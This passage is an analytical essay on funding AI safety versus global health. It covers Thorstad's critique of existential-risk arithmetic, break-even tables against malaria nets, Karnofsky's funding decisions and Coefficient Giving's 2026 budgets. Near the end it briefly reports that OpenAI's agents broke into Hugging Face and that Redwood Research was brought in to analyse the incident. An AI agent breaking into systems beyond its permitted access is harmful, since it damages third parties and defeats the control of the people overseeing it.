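Saving humanity this century is worth 10^14 lives only if humanity then survives for a very long time. Many people who see enormous value in reducing existential risk also think the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the second belief undermines the first.

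Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries a 20% risk of ending humanity's future. If people survive this century, they can expect about five centuries in total, including this one. Cutting this century's risk by a hundredth, from 20% to 19.8%, therefore adds 0.002 × 5 = 0.01 expected centuries. If the risk is 2% per century, cutting this century's risk by a hundredth lowers it by only 0.02 percentage points, but people who survive can expect about 50 centuries, so the gain is again 0.01. In both cases, removing this century's risk completely would add only one expected century.

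Cutting risk is worth more if each century is better than the last. If the value of successive centuries rises in equal steps, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v ÷ r, where v is the value of this century and r is the risk per century. Thorstad uses this formula in a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre to show that at a 20% risk per century, eliminating this century's risk is worth five times v. Someone who thinks the risk is 100 times higher should value the same proportional cut 100 times less.

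The next table applies the idea to the $1 billion example, with 10 billion lives in each century.

| Risk in every later century | Expected future lives | Chance of a fast takeoff at which AI work matches nets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | 0.36% |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 1 in 5,500 |
| 0.01% | 100 trillion (10^14) | 1 in 550,000 |

If the risk stays at 20%, counting future generations as well as people alive now makes AI work about six times as valuable, rather than 12,000 times. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure holds only if the risk averages about 1 in 10,000 per century, a thousandth of Ord's estimate for AI alone over the next hundred years.

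Thorstad extends the criticism in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. According to a summary of the paper, leading models leave out important factors and so inflate the value of reducing the risk. One of these factors is that small risks accumulate. A critic of the paper illustrates this in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* with a risk of 0.001% every thousand years, which leaves only a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years.

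That example makes the effect look larger than it is. At that risk, humanity would still last 100 million years on average, so Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives would fall only about tenfold. Accumulated risk greatly reduces the stakes only if the risk in each century stays fairly high.

The best reply is that the risk, though high now, may soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. This could happen if people settled other planets, for example, or used well-controlled AI to prevent later disasters. Thorstad finds the hypothesis poorly supported.

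But a long, safe future doesn't have to be likely to matter. If there is a 10% chance that the risk soon falls to 0.01% per century, the expected number of future lives is still about 10^13, and the break-even chance of a takeoff is 1 in 55,000. To keep future generations from dominating the calculation, a critic has to show that such a future is very improbable or give a reason to discount it.

If the main reason to expect a safe future is that superhuman AI will protect it, someone who doubts that such AI is possible should lower their estimates of both the probability of a takeoff and the stakes.

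### What a donor can do

A donor who accepts expected value without limits should give where the stakes multiplied by the probability come out largest, which by most of these estimates is existential risk. They should adjust every estimate for error, allow for the chance that a project does harm, and accept that they will almost certainly never see a result. They must also be willing to leave AI for a project that is even less likely to succeed, if its stakes are large enough to outweigh the lower probability. A donor who would refuse to switch is already limiting how far they follow expected value, and would do better to state that limit.

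We could simply cap the value of the future at ten times that of the present generation. AI work then matches nets when the chance of a takeoff is about 0.22%. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and any such cap can lead to strange choices like the one that depends on ancient Egypt. But it gives future people considerable weight without making the decision depend entirely on a guess about 10^24 lives.

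A donor could also divide the money. Suppose a donor with $1 billion counts only people alive now and thinks the chance of a takeoff is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%.

| Choice | Expected lives saved if the chance is 10% | If it is 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI work | 820,000 | 8,200 | 414,000 |
| Half to each | 501,000 | 95,000 | 298,000 |
| All to nets | 182,000 | 182,000 | 182,000 |

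Splitting the money lowers the average by more than a quarter but gives a much better result if the lower figure is right. A donor who cares only about the average shouldn't split it unless returns diminish, but one who distrusts the 10% might reasonably accept the lower average.

Measuring the disputed figure can be worth more than either. If a study could tell this donor which figure was right before they gave the money, they would choose AI in one case and nets in the other, and save about 501,000 lives on average. They should be willing to spend up to $173 million of the $1 billion on such a study. A real study would be less conclusive and so worth less, but many useful studies would cost far less than that. For instance, an experiment that randomly assigns research teams different amounts of computing power could narrow the range for r.

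Bostrom suggested that funding analysis of existential risks might be the most cost-effective way to reduce them, and Greaves and MacAskill also see research as a way to improve later spending. A donor who counts 10^14 future lives would choose AI work over bed nets whether the takeoff probability is 10% or 0.1%, so a better estimate of it wouldn't change that choice. The donor would learn more from studies of which safety work reduces the risk and which increases it.

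## Compare the result with what funders have done

Holden Karnofsky has explained at length why he refused to fund work on AI risk in 2012 and why he made it a priority in 2016. Doubts about a fast takeoff contributed to his refusal, but other judgements mattered more in both decisions.

### The charity GiveWell turned down

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small charity where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. The institute's staff thought that AI vastly more intelligent than people might arrive within 20 to 100 years and be too powerful to stop. They wanted to work out in advance how to give such an AI goals that fit human ones. In 2010, GiveWell called the risks from AI enormous and worth serious discussion, but didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

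In the 2012 review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky made three main objections to its argument:

1. **Untested theory.** Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the AI's goals, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.
2. **Tools and agents.** The institute assumed that AI would act on goals of its own. Karnofsky expected something more like Google Maps, which ranks the routes and leaves the driver to choose.
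3. **No sudden jump.** The institute's work would matter only if AI advanced in a "discrete jump". He thought specialised AI would probably improve step by step, and change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless.

Only the objection about a sudden jump concerns takeoff. Karnofsky noted that self-improving algorithms had led to few "explosions" in software so far, and that nobody had publicly argued for the likelihood of a jump. In an earlier exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute, he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed (GiveWell, 2011).

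Someone sure of a fast takeoff could still have agreed with Karnofsky's decision, because a fast takeoff leaves less time for experiments and so strengthens the objection about untested theory. Karnofsky also wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if the only doubts had been about how soon such AI would come, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people.

He also criticised the organisation for having few impressive endorsements and rarely testing itself against measurable goals, and noted that in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors to withhold their money, and suggested that those who cared about existential risk put it in a fund for other organisations in the field. Some of the institute's supporters had told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument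 as a form of Pascal's mugging, and pointed out that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He and Yudkowsky later argued that a tool AI would have safety problems of its own, and that comparing such approaches was part of the work they proposed.

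They were more right about agents. OpenAI's researchers now run several workdays' worth of agent time for every day a person works. Karnofsky was more right about the order of events, because useful but limited AI did come first, and safety researchers can now experiment on it.

### Why he changed his mind

By 2016, Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and mainly distributed the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his account of what had happened since the review. Most importantly, he changed how he interpreted AI researchers' silence. He had assumed they ignored the institute because they knew of strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in the field and came to think that most of their colleagues were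 uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* confirmed this for Karnofsky. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky was not persuaded by the criticisms he read, and none of the researchers used his own argument about tools. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

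He was right to stop treating experts' silence as a sign that they had an unstated rebuttal, but this only removes a reason for doubt. Someone who had cut an estimate from 10% to 5% because experts were silent should return it to 10%, and would need other evidence to go higher.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, described the speed of progress from subhuman to superhuman AI as "highly uncertain". It gave the example of chess programs, which took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. It still concluded that a plausible danger with very high stakes was worth preparing for.

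### The probability behind the 2016 decision

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Both revolutions took generations, so the definition doesn't require a fast takeoff. Without the 10% estimate, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of his organisation's causes, but not so high a priority.

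The case depended much more on when AI would arrive than on how quickly it would then improve. AI that reached human level in 2030 and took ten years to go far beyond it would have fitted his argument well, even though that is not a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff that started from human level in 2080 and took three months would have fitted it badly.

Karnofsky then argued that the cause was important, neglected and reasonably tractable. His article, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is separate from the 2015 investigation but has the same main title. The main dangers he described were misuse and accidents. Rapid, unexpected progress could make both worse by leaving society less time to prepare, but he didn't assume it would happen.

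Speed had more influence on what he left out. He gave job losses and inequality lower priority, partly because he expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond. He also thought them less extreme and less neglected. Someone worried about present harms could answer that gradual harms still matter, and that people may not use the time they have to respond.

Karnofsky's main technical advisers on timing were three close friends, including Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, and he warned that they weren't a representative sample. He also worried about being in an echo chamber, so his team asked 35 AI researchers to talk and had 25 conversations. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few well-known researchers they thought might be highly sceptical declined. The conversations were therefore stronger evidence that AI researchers were open to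 the topic than that they agreed with him.

### A billion dollars for AI and a billion for health

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, directed over $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The figures for AI and biosecurity are in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the figure for GiveWell is in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

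| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| GiveWell's recommendations | – | – | $1 billion |

AI therefore received at most 35% of the money in 2025. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. The entries for 2026 already add up to over $2.1 billion, excluding animal welfare and the rest of its health work. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts the year's total at $2 billion, which is either too low or counts payments rather than commitments.

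The head of its AI and biosecurity work gives two main reasons for the growth: many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, and charities need time to hire and plan before a possible wave of new donations. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, says he has changed his mind too. He had kept expecting AI progress to slow down, but people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted it much more accurately than he had.

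Most of this reasoning is also about when transformative AI will arrive. Coefficient Giving considers most of its AI work worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off, and has one team that plans for its arrival within a few years. The clearest preparation for a fast takeoff may be faster grant approval. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and a $10 million grant to involve leading mathematicians in AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. If approval took a year, a grant proposed at the start of a nine-month takeoff would not be approved until after the takeoff had ended.

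The increase for health was even more sudden. Coefficient Giving had planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, but in July it raised this to $1 billion, which it describes as a one-off increase. It expects other donors to give much more in the coming years, so it wants to fund the best opportunities while saving a life is still relatively cheap.

Expecting rapid change from AI was a secondary reason for Coefficient Giving to spend more on vaccines and bed nets this year. If transformative AI goes well, the funder expects it to make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid, so money for health does more good if donors spend it soon. The same forecast can therefore be a reason to give sooner to both AI and malaria work, which a donor who sees them as alternatives can miss.

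### Dividing money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving tries to move money between its funds until the last dollar in each does the same amount of good. Within global health, staff can do this with a common measure. In 2026 they relaxed their standard from about $50 per year of healthy life saved to about $100, partly to bring it closer to GiveWell's.

No such measure covers malaria, chickens and human extinction, so Coefficient Giving divides its money between several worldviews. This keeps its giving from depending entirely on one view of how much animals and future generations count. Berger also sees some value in balancing risky grants for research and policy with GiveWell's safer, better-tested programmes. A colleague thinks the comparison of cost-effectiveness already includes that benefit.

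If one worldview is right, the money this approach assigns to the others does less good than it could have. Giving each worldview its own budget also makes the allocation less sensitive to the probability of a fast takeoff. Under a pure expected-value calculation, raising that probability from 1% to 4% can move the entire budget from nets to AI, as in the earlier break-even examples. With separate budgets, the same change mostly affects which projects are chosen within the AI budget.

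Members of the effective altruism movement also prefer to spread resources. About 1,850 people rated causes in the movement's 2024 survey. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, for each cause, at least half of them thought it should receive significant resources or more. Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys.

Views on some causes were more divided. Over a third rated climate change near the top, while a similar share wanted it to receive little or nothing. Only 19% put mental health at or near the top. These ratings are a poor guide to members' views on takeoff speed, because someone who expects a slow takeoff can still rate AI risk highly.

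### Private money and public money

In 2015, Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the former Singularity Institute each had about $1 million a year for work on AI risk, and Elon Musk had just given $10 million for a three-year research programme. Together that came to about $5.5 million a year, so an extra million dollars would have raised spending by 18%. Coefficient Giving alone now commits about 180 times as much, so an extra million adds less than 0.1%. Karnofsky's argument that hardly anyone funds this work was very strong when he made it. It is much weaker today for AI safety as a whole, though particular projects can still lack money.

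In August, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, more than the $324.5 million cost of DART, NASA's test of asteroid deflection. Under Shulman and Thornley's proposal, the US government would spend at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance over a decade, an average of at most $1 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for 2026 match that yearly maximum.

The United States, Britain and several other countries have set up AI safety institutes, but Berger told Smith that the institutes have struggled to keep staff. He argues that charities can pay for technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire the people who gained it. But a charity that finds a dangerous AI system can't make a company switch it off, whereas NASA can deflect an asteroid without anyone else's cooperation.

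### Money from AI companies

Much of the new money Coefficient Giving expects would come from people who became rich through AI. In May, Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion, nearly twenty times the $2 billion Smith reports for Coefficient Giving. Their giving would still be less than 10% of all charitable giving in the United States.

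That is a forecast of what shareholders might give. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, but a higher share price doesn't fund grants until the owners sell or donate their shares. Berger said before the offering that he had basically no idea how much would come, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) lists three uncertain quantities: the value of the assets, the share that goes to charity soon, and the share of those donations that goes to global health. If each is half what the organisation expects, global health will receive an eighth of the expected amount. The organisation thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

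This also means that if investors decided AI progress was about to stall, AI companies' shares would probably fall, and bed net charities could lose donations along with AI safety charities.

The source of the money creates conflicts of interest. Someone whose wealth is in Anthropic shares would lose money if a government halted AI development, which gives them a reason to prefer research on making AI safe to campaigns for stopping it. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives. A grantmaker that hopes for their donations may hesitate to fund the company's harshest critics, even if no donor asks it to hold back.

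Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that the AI companies have in their rivalry. That is a reasonable answer about the rivalry, but Coefficient Giving still has an incentive to keep future donors happy. A stronger safeguard would be for donors without AI shares to fund the groups that evaluate Anthropic.

The same funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports much of the research on takeoff. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra both worked there until 2025. When people who share a funder and former colleagues agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. These ties don't make their findings wrong. Redwood Research still doubted that AI had made Anthropic's staff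 four times as productive, and Epoch AI still published estimates of r that are compatible with progress that fades.

### Whether AI takes money from measured benefits

The most serious criticism of these priorities is that people will die who could have been saved. At $5,500 per life, the $1 billion for AI could have saved about 182,000 people through malaria nets, though an extra billion would save fewer because GiveWell's best programmes already have funding. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). To find uses for the money, it has lowered its standard from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. If nets match its 2025 average of about 16 times the benchmark, a grant that only just meets the new standard saves a life for about $14,700, and $1 billion saves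 about 68,000 people.

That is a rough estimate of the loss from one year of the AI budget if the work achieves nothing. Coefficient Giving replies that the stakes justify a bet with a low chance of success, and Berger thinks the early bets look good in hindsight. Smith notes that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse how its agents broke into Hugging Face. This shows that the funding built useful expertise, but not that it reduced the risk of a catastrophe, which is the benefit that would have to outweigh 68,000 lives.

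The growth in health spending weakens the criticism, since Coefficient Giving has raised its support for GiveWell's programmes along with its AI budget. It also lowers the standard that AI work has to meet, because the next dollar spent on health does less good than before. On the earlier assumptions, with the average victim of a catastrophe losing 40 years of life, AI work meets a standard of $50 per healthy year if the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 6%, and a standard of $100 if it is above about 3%. But the AI budget has grown too, so the next dollar spent on AI probably does less good as well.

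Other critics object to what this kind of giving neglects. Smith asked Berger why Coefficient Giving doesn't do more to protect American democracy, on which its work depends. Berger replied that it does spend money on the United States, but that other problems have far fewer supporters. That argument gets weaker for AI safety as the field receives more money.

### If funders had ruled out a fast takeoff

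Funders rarely say what they would do if they changed one belief, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on the reasons they gave.

| Decision | Main reasons given | If they had thought a fast takeoff impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: don't recommend the Singularity Institute | Untested theory, tool AI, weak organisation | Same decision, with more confidence |
| 2016: make AI risk a priority | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, few other funders | Probably the same decision |
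| 2026: over $1 billion for AI | AI expected sooner, better opportunities, new donors expected | Probably still an increase, but a smaller one |
| 2026: $1 billion for GiveWell's programmes | New donors expected, transformative AI a secondary reason | Probably much the same |

The 2026 decision on AI is the hardest to judge. Some of the urgency comes from the pace of progress. A funder that was sure going from human-level to superhuman AI would take decades could wait for evidence about which safety work succeeds. It might spend more on laws and public institutions, which take years to build, and less on projects that must be ready within months.

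Coefficient Giving could clear up much of this by publishing two versions of its AI budget: one it would choose if it knew takeoff would last ten years, and one if it knew takeoff would last six months. Grants in both versions would not depend on a forecast of takeoff speed, so critics could concentrate on the rest.
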